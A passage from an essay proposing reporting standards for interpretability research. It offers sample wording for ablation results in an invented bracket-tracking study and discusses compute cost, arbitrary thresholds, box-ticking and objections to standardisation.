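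*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) makes a similar distinction for attention heads. A head may matter for the behaviour, carry readable information about it and have an ablation effect that researchers can reverse. According to the paper, researchers still need matched interventions that test a specific role before they can assign the head a meaning such as "tracks the bracket type".

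For the invented study, suitable wording would be:

- Strong result: "Replacing the two heads' outputs with their means reduced the correct bracket's lead in all five training runs, by 1.7 logits on average (95% interval 1.0 to 2.4). On these prompts, models trained this way use information from the heads to choose the closing bracket."
- Weak result, if mean ablation had reduced the lead by only 0.3 logits in the one model tested: "Setting the heads to zero reduced the lead by 2.9 logits, but replacing them with their means reduced it by only 0.3. The larger drop may reflect the unusual state that zeroing creates. There is little evidence that this model uses what the heads carry about the type of bracket."
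- Null result, if mean ablation had changed almost nothing: "Mean ablation reduced the lead by 0.1 logits (95% interval −0.1 to 0.3). The model can choose the right bracket without this information. The intact model may still use the heads, because other components may have compensated for their loss."

A study should report an interval for a null result as well as for a positive one. An estimate of 0.1 with an interval from −2 to 2.2 would show only that the study was too small.

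### Cost, thresholds and box-ticking

Most of the checks on a single model take little compute. In the invented study, the intact model, the three replacement values, the 45 random pairs and the two range-restricted ablations require 51 runs of the model per prompt, or 51,000 for 1,000 prompts. Recording the means and ranges adds several thousand more. By comparison, measuring the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on 100 prompts takes about 6.5 million runs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar case for its own tests, since most need no retraining and resampling can reuse saved activations.

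Retraining is expensive, and requiring it for every paper would exclude most academic groups from studying large models. The proposal therefore requires it only for claims about a class of models. Exploratory work also needs an exemption. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* excludes studies that generate hypotheses from its framework, and Joshi and colleagues say that their checklist shouldn't discourage such work. An exploratory paper could leave most of the table empty if it presents its mechanism as a hypothesis.

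The thresholds are arbitrary. No theory justifies calling a circuit sound at a Jaccard index of 0.81 and unsound at 0.79. Fixed thresholds also give researchers a reason to adjust their methods until they pass. A circuit can pass without explaining much. A single connection can pass the test of Méloux and colleagues, and a very large circuit can pass Mahale's, because the largest circuits in Mahale's study all led to the same claim. Researchers should therefore always publish the measured value and add a caveat when it doesn't meet the threshold. A regulator that has to accept or reject a claim needs a cutoff and should set it before seeing the results.

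Box-ticking is a more serious risk, because a completed form can make a poor study look careful. Lan and colleagues warn of this false sense of rigour, and their own tool illustrates it. The tool uses a language model to check whether a written explanation of a circuit contains evidence for ten criteria. A sample explanation of the names circuit met eight and failed the two on different random seeds and ties between connections. But the tool reads the text without repeating the experiments, so authors could raise their score by writing the right sentences. Even without this problem, a count of passed checks means little. In the heart-attack audit, one unsuitable measure invalidated a study that had passed all the other checks.

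Lin and Liu accept that sections on assumptions could become a formality, and want reviewers to distinguish real tests from routine statements. Reviewers will probably find this hard. In Lin and Liu's own study, two coders judging whether papers disclosed their assumptions agreed in only 57% of cases, partly because they differed over whether an informal remark about limitations counted. Entries that require a number leave less room for such disagreement. If researchers also publish the result for every prompt, random draw and training run, others can recalculate those numbers. Publishing these results still won't reveal an analysis that the researchers ran and left out, which is the main reason to register the plan in advance.

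Some researchers will also object that interpretability is too young for standards, or that its methods change too quickly. Lan and colleagues reply that general approaches such as activation patching are likely to last, and that early drafts of a standard would show where the field disagrees. They also cite a 2001 standard in biology that set out the minimum information to report about experiments measuring the activity of many genes at once. A reporting standard restricts methods less than critics fear, because researchers can use any replacement value as long as they say which one. The numerical thresholds are the part most likely to become outdated, and the field should revise them once more studies have published the variation between their training runs.
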